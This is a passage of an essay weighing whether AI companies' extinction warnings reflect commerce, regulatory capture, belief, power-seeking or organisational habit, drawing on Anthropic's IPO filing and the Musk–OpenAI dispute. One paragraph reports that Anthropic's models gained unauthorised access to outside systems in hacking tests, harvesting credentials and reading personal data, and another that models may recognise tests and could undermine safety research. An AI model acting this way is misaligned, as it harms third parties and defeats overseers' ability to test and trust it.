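Many people who give the same warnings have little to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has stayed in academic research. Academics can gain attention and grants from alarming predictions, but hardly as much as an executive can gain from shares. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives" (Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*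 (2026)). These examples show that people can arrive at the warning without a commercial reason, though they don't explain why a chief executive gives it.

Defenders of the companies cite *Machines of Loving Grace*, a hopeful essay that Amodei published in October 2024, when Anthropic was trying to raise money. But that is a single essay, and cheerful predictions may attract investors better than warnings do. Critics can reply that Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1, 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing, and that "When AI Builds Itself" appeared three days later. The essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes the two dates but rejects the charge of hypocrisy, because Anthropic had accepted a real loss that spring for one of its safety positions.

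Coincidences like this were likely anyway. Anthropic closed funding rounds in March and September 2025 and in February and May 2026, and on 20 November it announced that its sale of shares to the public had closed. The three months before each of those dates add up to 15 of the 24 months from December 2024 to November 2026, so a warning issued on a random day in that period had a more than 60 per cent chance of falling in one of them. A proper test would compare how often each executive issued warnings in those 15 months and in the other nine, and nobody seems to have done this.

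Investors may not like warnings. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) reported in June that bankers wanted the companies to tone down the fear before they listed on the stock market. That September, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. The State of AI quotes him as saying that the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade was above 10 per cent, and that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". If the bankers were right, these statements were bad marketing to investors, and it is hard to see how they would have attracted customers.

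Altman's record bears on the advertising argument differently, because his warnings were not loudest when OpenAI most needed money. He spoke bluntly about extinction when OpenAI was small, but in September 2024, as it was raising $6.6 billion, he published an essay on the future of AI that did not mention extinction. Two years later he supported Amodei's call for a slowdown and postponed OpenAI's own listing. He might have changed his mind each time, or adjusted his message to what investors and politicians wanted to hear.

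### Whether a profitable warning can be true

Proof that Amodei's warnings helped Anthropic's sales would make them weaker evidence of danger, but it would not show that they are false. A roofer who says that your roof leaks will earn money from the repair, and may still be right. If a company would issue a warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning should not change what we believe about the danger, and we have to examine the danger itself.

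AI companies' warnings can be compared with other people's judgements. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, most of whom had no stake in a frontier developer. Depending on how they worded the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, though researchers who worried may have been more willing to answer. Neither greed nor sincerity settles whether a danger is real, since a person can sincerely believe in one that does not exist.

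### What Anthropic told investors

If warnings attract investors, one would expect Anthropic's prospectus to feature them prominently, and at first sight it does. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages are about risks. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that SpaceX, which includes xAI, devoted about 38 of the 277 pages in its prospectus to risks. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it act with great autonomy.

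The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing proves little. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. But the risk section from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company not widely seen as a threat to humanity, ran to 50,400 words. The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks.

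Securities law gives companies good reason to include warnings in a prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue if a prospectus contained a false statement about something important or was misleading because it left something out. They have no similar claim against a company for overstating a risk. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have included the risk of extinction even if the company's leaders privately thought it was nonsense, because Amodei and his staff had talked about it in public for years.

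Suppose a reader initially thinks Anthropic's leaders are as likely to believe in the danger as not. If believers would certainly print the warning, and disbelievers would print it 90 per cent of the time, reading it should raise the reader's confidence that the leaders believe it from 50 to about 53 per cent. Anthropic's statements of good intentions call for the same caution. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" and reported a statement that the company can't assure investors it will achieve that purpose.

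The specific admissions are more useful. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of hacking ability. One model used a password it found to gain administrator access, collected more passwords and other credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

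Anthropic also told investors that models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits what the tests can show. It added that its models increasingly do its safety research, so a badly behaved model could undermine that research. These statements are awkward for a company that sells reliability, and they make it hard to say that Anthropic made up its concerns about control, though they don't prove that its leaders expect a catastrophe.

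Anthropic's prospectus describes the largest danger in surprisingly muted terms. thezvi complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the control of AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, "downplaying the danger quite a lot". The prospectus says that concern about existential risk exists "within our organization", but a reader would not guess from the words "could pose" that the chief executive's estimate of that risk starts at 10 per cent.

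This bears on the advertising argument. Anthropic was addressing potential investors, and the law made it safe to say more, yet it was less alarming than Amodei and Hubinger had been in public. It apparently did not think that talk of extinction would sell shares, though the milder language may just reflect how lawyers usually write.

Extinction is also an odd risk to warn investors about, since it would wipe out all their other investments too. Smaller failures matter more to the share price. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), thought the more immediate question was whether misbehaving models would stop AI companies from growing. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's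 own models had done no harm.

### Regulation as a weapon against rivals

George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out new competitors. When regulators come to serve the industry they oversee, economists call it regulatory capture. Bode applies these ideas to AI in *Selling You The End Of The World*. He thinks executives frighten lawmakers into passing rules that the companies get to write, which would disadvantage smaller or foreign competitors. Critics of Anthropic say much the same, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). Anthropic and Amodei say their concern is sincere.

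Paperwork costs about the same whatever a company's size, so a large company might welcome it as a burden on smaller rivals. Suppose a law requires audits that cost every developer $20 million a year. Anthropic would pay 0.03 per cent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, while a start-up with sales of $40 million would pay half of its revenue. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing. A company that wants to burden small rivals should therefore support laws with high fixed costs and oppose exemptions for small companies.

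The larger developers have mostly done otherwise. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the bill, then said the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder successor, SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. These bills would have given Anthropic little advantage over start-ups, and its largest rivals could afford to comply as easily as it could.

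Some of Anthropic's critics accuse it of wanting too little regulation. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, from an online forum of the effective altruism movement, summarises complaints that the company opposed an independent agency, whistleblower protections and enforcement before any harm occurs. The critics also say that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrongly claimed that New York's RAISE Act would hurt small companies. Even if he was wrong, a company that hoped to hurt small companies would be unlikely to raise that objection. The complaints are consistent with a company that wants light rules for itself.

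Capture explains some of Anthropic's other positions better. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that in June 2026 Amodei proposed compulsory testing by independent auditors and a government power to block dangerous releases. Such rules would restrict Anthropic too, but they might be harder on developers that give away their models' weights, which Anthropic does not do, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Anthropic has also long supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, which hold back Chinese rivals at Nvidia's expense, not Anthropic's. However, someone who feared powerful AI in the hands of an authoritarian government would want the same limits, as would a company that wanted to stop racing but could not safely stop by itself.

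Economists call such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", a phrase Bruce Yandle introduced in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because Sunday was their best day for business. Voters could not tell from the bootleggers' profits whether Sunday drinking did harm, but the profits were a reason to read the details of the law. It is also sensible to read the details when an AI company offers to help write a law.

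### Where the political money went

Two networks of campaign groups fought over AI in the November 2026 American elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the totals.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it wants | stricter rules for AI | light federal rules |
| Donors include | Dario Amodei and Anthropic employees | Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen |
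| Spending | more than $63 million, by its own count | at least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time |

Leading the Future's better record means little, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary in New York. Public First spent $15 million to support him, Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, and he lost. After that, both networks mostly avoided close races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

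The split between the donors is hard to reconcile with the capture argument. OpenAI and Anthropic are both large developers with similar products, so a law that protected large developers should have appealed to both. Yet according to Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, OpenAI lobbied aggressively against state safety rules. Its president also funded a campaign against them, while Anthropic and its chief executive funded the other side. Perhaps Anthropic already did most of what the laws required and expected them to cost OpenAI more. But then Anthropic would be trying to hurt a rival of similar standing, which is a different charge from trying to crush start-ups.

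For most of the year, OpenAI's public statements conflicted with the political spending linked to it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned of extinction and had once asked Congress to license powerful models, while the company fought much weaker rules. That pattern fits the distraction argument better than anything Anthropic has done. Brockman was spending his own money, though, and he and Altman may not agree. Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade, and he spent more than $445 million on the election. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that roughly $224 million of his money supported Republicans in Texas, although Trump, who leads their party, calls fear of AI a hoax. Musk has many other interests in Washington, so his donations are weak evidence of what he thinks about AI.

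Anthropic's donations were consistent with its public statements, but they were a small sacrifice. The company gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the network's policy arm (Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026)). That is about five hours of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Relative to the value of their shares, Amodei's personal gift of $1 million was like $5 from someone with $100,000, and Brockman's gift of $25 million to Leading the Future was like about $80. A hostile White House may cost Anthropic far more than the donations did.

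Anthropic says Public First Action can't use the company's money to influence elections, but that restriction may matter less than it seems. On the day of Anthropic's first gift, the group announced advertisements praising Senator Marsha Blackburn's work on children's online safety while she was running for governor of Tennessee.

Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million. He withdrew the offer after the Bores race, when large numbers of OpenAI employees objected. Many of them owned shares in the company, which the money was supposed to protect from regulation.

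## Explanations by belief and by the pursuit of power

The OpenAI employees who objected to Brockman's donations were opposing a campaign meant to protect their own shares. A mission explanation can account for this because it attributes decisions to what leaders and staff believe about AI and the good or harm it will do. A power explanation attributes decisions to the wish for control, influence or standing, whether or not it pays. Both cover conduct that money explains badly, but either can be made to fit almost anything.

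### Why people build what they fear

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic have justified their companies with much the same argument:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, perhaps soon, and nobody can prevent it.
2. How well this goes depends partly on how careful the leading developers are.
3. Careful people have to be at the frontier to make a difference, because safety research needs the most capable models and governments listen to the companies that have them.
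4. Staying at the frontier costs billions, so a careful developer must raise capital, earn revenue and keep up with its rivals.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces an email of 25 May 2015 in which Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He also suggested that the technology could belong to the world through a nonprofit, while the staff would get start-up pay if it worked.

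OpenAI added the third step in its 2018 charter, saying that it had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some dangers may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* finds the same reasoning in the company's prospectus and calls it a paradox, since more powerful AI is also more likely to behave dangerously. The fourth step appears in Altman's testimony, reported in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

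The argument depends on whether a careful developer that joins the race lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the added competition raises it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the developer has a one in four chance of winning, and that the risk is 10 per cent if it wins and 20 per cent if anyone else does. Joining then reduces the overall risk from 20 to 17.5 per cent. But an extra competitor may make everybody hurry. If that adds more than 2.5 percentage points to the risk, whoever wins, the developer should have stayed out.

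In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao disputes the first step of this argument, saying that OpenAI brought about what it called inevitable. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but its leaders declined to pool the company's computing power to train a giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese investors also held back until then. Others would presumably have built such models eventually, so the disagreement is about how many years sooner OpenAI made this happen.

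Whether or not the argument is sound, belief in it explains OpenAI's early years better than money does. The founders set up a nonprofit, in which nobody can own shares, although Musk had said in an email of November 2015, published by OpenAI (2024), that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. They then spent years teaching software to play a video game and a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that when OpenAI lost recruits, it was almost entirely over pay, which suggests that many of those who came were giving up money. Sutskever seems to have held his beliefs literally. Fortune (2025) describes his plan for a doomsday bunker, which he is unlikely to have invented to please investors.

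Being a nonprofit can also be a good tactic. In the same January 2018 email, Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool", and his list of ways to keep it began with trying to remain a nonprofit. Fourteen months later OpenAI set up its capped-profit company. But he also wrote that it wouldn't matter who won if everyone died, and he could believe that while also noticing that such a belief helps with recruitment.

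### What the mission has to rule out

The problem starts with the fourth step, because if revenue serves the mission, so does almost anything that brings in revenue. The mission can then explain both an early launch, as a way to keep the careful company ahead, and a late one, as evidence that the company is careful.

Hao describes a case from 2019, when Amodei worked at OpenAI. He had warned about the dangers of the company's language model GPT-2, and a larger model might make those dangers worse. He concluded that OpenAI should build larger models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it could use its lead to make them safe. He wanted to train the next one on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. He may have been right, but a worry about large models had become a reason to build one quickly. In June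 2020 OpenAI began selling access to the result, GPT-3.

A mission explanation can be tested only if it specifies a profitable step the company would refuse. OpenAI committed to such a refusal in its charter, promising to stop competing with a careful project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. The promise would typically take effect once the project had a better than even chance of success within two years. The race models imply that a company that cared only about the outcome would also stop competing and help.

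But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and the founders of AI companies have rarely thought their rivals careful enough. Altman and Musk did not trust Google. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, Sutskever left to start his own company, and Musk founded xAI. Each could say that a more responsible developer had entered the race, but each had also added a competitor. If founders trust only themselves with the mission, their belief in it is hard to tell from a desire to be in charge.

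### The fight over who would control OpenAI

In 2017 OpenAI's founders agreed on the goal and largely agreed that they needed a for-profit company, but they fell out over who would run it. Most of the surviving documents come from OpenAI, which published them while Musk was suing it, so the selection probably favours OpenAI.

Early that September Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, wrote to Brockman that Musk sounded unwilling to negotiate about owning 50 to 60 per cent. Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial* (2026) has a much higher figure in its headline. Zilis's message is better evidence because she wrote it at the time, though Musk may have asked for different amounts at different stages.

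Musk set out his plan for the board in an email a week later. He would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have three seats, so that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He added that this would change quickly, because he expected the board to grow to perhaps 16, which would reduce his share of the votes to a quarter. OpenAI describes his demand as "absolute control", which is more than he asked for in the email. But under his plan, new directors would need the approval of all but one of the existing ones, so any two of Musk's four could have kept the board at seven and left him with a majority for as long as he liked.

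Altman's testimony in May 2026 fits this reading. He said Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. He also said that when the others asked what would happen if Musk died, Musk suggested that control might pass to his children (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'Hair-Raising' Conditions* reports that Altman recalled Musk wanting to work only on companies he "totally controlled". Altman was defending his own job, so his word alone would be weak evidence. But Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman in 2023 and had little reason to flatter him, told the court that Musk's push for a controlling stake had felt aggressive (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

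On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might use AGI to become a dictator, and they saw no sense in making it possible for Musk to become one instead. They told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also wrote that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions, and that this was why they had not objected to Musk's control sooner. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over.

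People rarely admit such things to partners whose goodwill they need, so the confession is more believable than anything said in court. It also fits Brockman's journal entry from the same month about reaching a billion dollars. The writers say that money had made them careless about power, and that they returned to the subject because of the mission.

Musk next proposed that Tesla, his car company, absorb OpenAI and give it an immediate budget of a billion dollars. OpenAI quotes an email he forwarded with approval, which suggested that Tesla could be its "cash cow". The others refused. Brockman wrote in notes from November 2017, which OpenAI later published, that they would have liked a for-profit company but preferred the nonprofit to Tesla. The two men who had just admitted to thinking too much about money turned down a rich parent company and looked for donors instead. They may have hoped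 to earn more later by staying independent, but a simpler explanation is that they didn't want to work for Musk.

Altman testified that Musk left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI, not over a principle. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman cited an email from December 2018 in which Musk gave OpenAI no chance of mattering against Google. But Musk wrote that email ten months after he left the board. An email of 31 January 2018, just before he left, better supports Altman's claim, because it said that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

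### What the control was for

People can want control for its own sake, for the money it brings or to protect a mission. Asking what they would accept in exchange for it helps to tell these motives apart. Someone who wants money should give up control for a high enough price, and someone protecting a mission should accept limits that protect it equally well, such as a board that can dismiss them. Someone who refuses both probably wants control for its own sake.

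The evidence about Musk is mixed. OpenAI says he told the others that he didn't care about equity for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. On that account, he wanted control in order to get money for a different mission. OpenAI also says he later declined several offers of shares, which would have given him money without control. Together with his refusal to sign a limit, this suggests that control mattered to him more than wealth. Musk's own explanation was that he was the largest donor and his stake should reflect that. Altman testified that Musk trusted only himself to make the right decisions when they weren't obvious to other people. Anyone who sincerely believes that has a mission-based reason to demand complete control, so even Musk's refusal doesn't settle whether he was acting on belief or pursuing power.

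Musk tried again in February 2025. Botros (2025) reports that he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and that he wanted Altman to abandon the planned restructuring. Stopping the restructuring would have preserved the charity's role, but it would also have cost OpenAI, a competitor of Musk's company xAI, billions in promised investment.

Altman's only stake in OpenAI is an indirect one through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run, so it is more natural to suspect him of seeking power than of greed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him in 2023, testified that the reasons included his resistance to the board's oversight. Anthropic's founders hold a controlling share that carries no claim on profits, so its direct purpose can't be money. But there is less reason to suspect them of seeking power, because they let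 an outside trust choose most of the directors, though they may be able to overrule it with the employees' help.

Personal rivalry is a narrower motive than power. A leader driven by rivalry, unlike one driven by power, would treat one competitor worse than others who are just as threatening. Altman told the court that Musk was acting out of jealousy, and Musk has called Altman a swindler. Musk's company rents data centres to Anthropic, whose models compete with Grok at least as much as OpenAI's do. A purely commercial rival would have little reason to supply Anthropic and sue OpenAI. But Musk had helped to fund OpenAI in its early years, which gave him a grievance that he could not have against Anthropic.

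### China as a reason

Developers who say they must move fast because of China are using the mission argument with China in Google's place. Musk made this argument on 21 July 2017, when he forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to get OpenAI's technology, and wrote, "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman agreed and proposed a for-profit company from 2018 and, at an unspecified later date, a government project.

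Schneier and Sanders (*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, 2023) think that some people who talk this way are genuinely worried about national security and that others want money. They note that technology considered critical to defence usually avoids oversight more easily. They point to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who warned policymakers about China while investing in the national security business. Such investments are grounds for suspicion, though people also invest in things because they believe in them.

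Dates can help distinguish a reason from a pretext. Brockman's messages from 13 July 2017 record that Musk already doubted whether a nonprofit was the right structure, eight days before Musk sent the article. China was "another reason" for a decision that the founders were already making because of the cost of computing.

It also matters whether the reason supports the company's particular actions. Fear of China is an argument for American developers to pool their work, or for Brockman's government project, but it does much less to explain why those developers race each other. In December 2024, OpenAI wrote that it was critical for the United States to remain the leader in AI, but the post was an attack on Musk's lawsuit, and both sides in that dispute were American.

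A company that sincerely believes its stated reason should sometimes accept a loss for it. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, and Amodei later said that cutting off firms linked to China's ruling party had meant giving up several hundred million dollars. That is a noticeable loss for a company whose revenue that year was $4.58 billion. A change in China's position would settle whether the reason is sincere. If China accepted limits that outsiders could check, and American developers then found a new reason to carry on, the old one would look like a pretext.

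### Safety while it is cheap

One version of the power explanation, from early 2026, holds that a frontier developer behaves as if it were maximising its own power, meaning above all its ability to build more capable models. This doesn't require anybody to crave power. On this view, the company's concern for safety is real but shallow, a set of habits that influence what it does until one of them seriously gets in the way of growth. The company then bends or drops that habit.

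The argument counts almost everything as a safety habit, including research teams, release policies, positions on regulation and the leaders' view of themselves as responsible people. It makes several predictions:

- The company will pay for many safety projects but not for a promising one that needs a large share of its resources. The example is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which never got its computing power.
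- It will keep its safety policies until they block a very profitable release.
- It will speak in favour of regulation or a pause until it has a chance to bring about one that would really bind it.
- Well-meaning employees will find reasons to accept each of these decisions, and those who can't will resign or lose their jobs.

Cheap here means cheap relative to the company's total resources. By this standard, a project that costs millions and has no commercial use can still be no evidence of what the company would do under pressure. The claim is about how the whole company behaves, much as Friedman's was about firms and profit, so the leaders may be as sincere as the staff. The claim also relies on selection, since a developer that put safety first would supposedly not stay at the frontier for long. The bleakest prediction is that companies that managed to control superhuman AI would use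 it to fight each other, and that the rest of humanity would die as a side effect.

Has any developer in the past four years done something for safety that really cost it? The argument's author asked this and could think of one possible case, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over restrictions on the use of its models, which was still going on. The author expected one of four outcomes. Anthropic might give in at once, or give in when the government invoked the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct private industry. It might appear to win and then yield little by little. Or it might refuse, and the government would destroy it. Two other outcomes would have substantially improved the author's opinion of Anthropic:

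1. The partnership continues on the same terms, and the Pentagon doesn't wear the company down afterwards.
2. The partnership ends at great cost to Anthropic, which survives and remains a frontier developer.

Few people who accuse AI companies of bad motives say beforehand what would change their minds. The first condition is hard to check, because a company that gave way in secret would look like one that had held firm. The fourth expected outcome would have counted in the argument's favour even though Anthropic would have sacrificed everything for a principle, which makes sense if the theory is about which companies survive but not if it is about what companies are willing to do. Anthropic refused and the Pentagon named it a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists an August court ruling that this was unlawful retaliation.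 Whether the second condition has been met depends on how much the refusal cost.

### Delays and computing power

The most useful reply is that safety work can't interfere much with building models, but that this still leaves plenty of room for it. People who build models hate it when a safety review pushes back their release date. They mind much less if a safety team takes 5 per cent of the computing power, and hardly at all if the team works without getting in their way.

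A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a developer's computing power grows 2.4-fold a year, the rate at which the cost of the largest training runs has risen. Permanently giving up 5 per cent of it would put the developer about three weeks behind, and the gap would not widen. Working 5 per cent more slowly would leave it about 18 days behind after one year and three months behind after five. The goodwill might run out with larger sacrifices, because giving up 20 per cent of all computing power would put the developer three months behind at once.

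A safety team that never delays anything can still do valuable work, though critics answered that such a team is simply inexpensive publicity for the company. Five per cent of a frontier developer's computing power can support a great deal of research, which is no less valuable for making the company look good. But some dangers can only be handled by a delay, such as a serious problem that testers find a week before a launch.

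Another reply was that power is not a single quantity. A developer might gain influence by courting governments or by winning over the public, and if it cannot tell which brings more, its beliefs can decide between them, even if it never knowingly gives up power. Someone also suggested testing whether a developer would support a law that binds it to its own voluntary promises. Anthropic had arguably passed this test already by endorsing California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and follow them. Anthropic was already publishing such plans, so it gave up little by endorsing the bill, as one would expect if the argument were right.

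A more cynical participant saw Anthropic's defiance of the Pentagon as a bid for power over the government. But if giving in and refusing both count as seeking power, the explanation can't predict which a company will do. Some conduct cited in the replies also fits the argument poorly. OpenAI's board dismissed a successful chief executive, DeepSeek gives away its best models, and Grok reflects Musk's whims. None of this obviously increases the companies' power, and most of it doesn't increase profit.

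Even the Superalignment promise may belong on that list. The person who made the point about delays argued that breaking the promise hurt OpenAI's reputation far more than making it had helped, so a company that cared only about itself would have promised less, kept its word or said nothing. On this view, OpenAI broke the promise because the upheaval on its board, between the promise and the end of the team, changed who had a say in the company.

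## Explanations by how organisations work

An organisational explanation attributes a company's decision to routines, imitation, culture or internal politics instead of a single aim. For example, if the upheaval on OpenAI's board led to the company's broken promise of chips for Superalignment, perhaps nobody decided to break it. One group of people promised the chips, and a somewhat different group later turned down the requests for them. Everyone involved has motives, but the company may have no single motive that explains everything it does, much as a parliament can pass a budget that no member would have written.

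### Targets and bargains

Richard Cyert and James March developed this idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They treated a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, investors and others who want different things and never fully settle their disagreements. Departments pursue their own targets, and managers attend to conflicting goals at different times. An AI developer might promise longer tests to its safety staff in spring and faster launches to its sales staff in summer, without anyone checking whether it can do both.

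Managers also don't compare every option to find the most profitable one, because information costs time and money. They mostly look for a new course when results fall short of a target, and they stop at the first option that seems good enough. The target itself moves. In Cyert and March's theory, the goal for period *t* is

*G*ₜ = *a*₁*G*ₜ₋₁ + *a*₂*E*ₜ₋₁ + *a*₃*C*ₜ₋₁,

where *G*ₜ₋₁ is the previous goal, *E*ₜ₋₁ is what the firm achieved, *C*ₜ₋₁ is what comparable firms achieved, and the three weights add up to one. Suppose a developer aimed for 100 million new users and got 120 million, while its rival got 200 million. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, its next goal is 130 million. If it does exactly as well as before, it will now fall short and start changing things, even if its profits are no worse.

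A document that Mira Murati wrote in September 2022 suggests that OpenAI worked partly in this way. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes it as a list of complaints that she apparently shared with Altman. She wrote that the company's most cited goal was $100 million in revenue and that, in Altman's view, "it didn't matter how we got to this number". She also complained that constant pressure to change priorities had produced an approach of "do-everything and do it fast". Someone maximising profit would care how the company reached the number, since some ways cost far more than others. But a revenue target is still a financial goal, and Murati was in dispute with Altman when she described his view.

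### Imitation and the spread of safety frameworks

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three processes that make organisations in the same field similar. In coercive change, a company changes because a government or another organisation it depends on demands it. In normative change, professionals with similar training and contacts bring the same ideas to different employers. In mimetic change, organisations that don't know what works copy others that seem successful. Alchian also thought businesses imitate one another, but he was explaining how profitable habits spread. In DiMaggio and Powell's account, a practice can spread because it makes an organisation look respectable, whether or not it improves results.

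"The Iron Cage Revisited" predicts that organisations will copy each other more when their goals are ambiguous and their technology is poorly understood, and both are true of AI safety. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and which precautions it will take if it finds them. OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in February 2025. All five frameworks cover help with biological weapons and link some measure of danger to stronger safeguards, although nobody knew where the thresholds should be.

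Copying is only one possible reason for the resemblance. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs that month, which looks more like a response to pressure than imitation, even though the promise was voluntary. Changing norms probably contributed too. An outside evaluation group now called METR helped develop the idea behind Anthropic's framework and promoted it to other developers. Safety researchers also often move between these companies.

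The explanations predict different things about who adopts a framework, when, and what it contains.

| | Copying | Pressure from regulators | Pressure from customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When companies adopt | soon after a prominent developer does | just before a law or deadline | when large buyers start asking |
| Who adopts first | companies least sure what to do | companies the rule covers | companies that sell to businesses |
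| What they write | the original's peculiarities, useful or not | what the rule lists | what buyers ask about |

Customer pressure is a poor explanation for Meta's framework, because Meta's main customers are advertisers, though it might have contributed to Anthropic's framework. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to have such frameworks, so new ones are poor evidence that companies copy each other.

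Unusual clauses are better evidence of copying, but they can still mislead. In October 2024 Anthropic added a statement that it might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead dangerously without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar statement in April 2025, though no regulator had asked for it. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but in the race models every developer has its own reason to want such an exception, so the two companies could easily have arrived at it separately. Drafts and internal emails would show which happened.

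### Warnings that become routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation can gradually accept a danger. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in its booster rockets, known as O-rings, had failed in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them.

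Vaughan found from the records that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures before the Challenger disaster. Engineers had found damage to the seals after earlier flights, made repairs and watched the shuttle return safely, so the damage came to count as an acceptable risk. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) called this process the normalisation of deviance. The usual explanation was that managers knowingly took the risk because of budgets and schedules, and Vaughan recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she too expected to find "amoral, calculating managers" before the records changed her mind. She concluded that production pressure did contribute, but mainly by shaping what people regarded as normal.

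The space shuttle's early safe flights were weaker evidence of its safety than they seemed. Challenger was destroyed on the programme's 25th flight. If every flight had carried a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the programme would still have had a 38 per cent chance of completing the first 24 without one.

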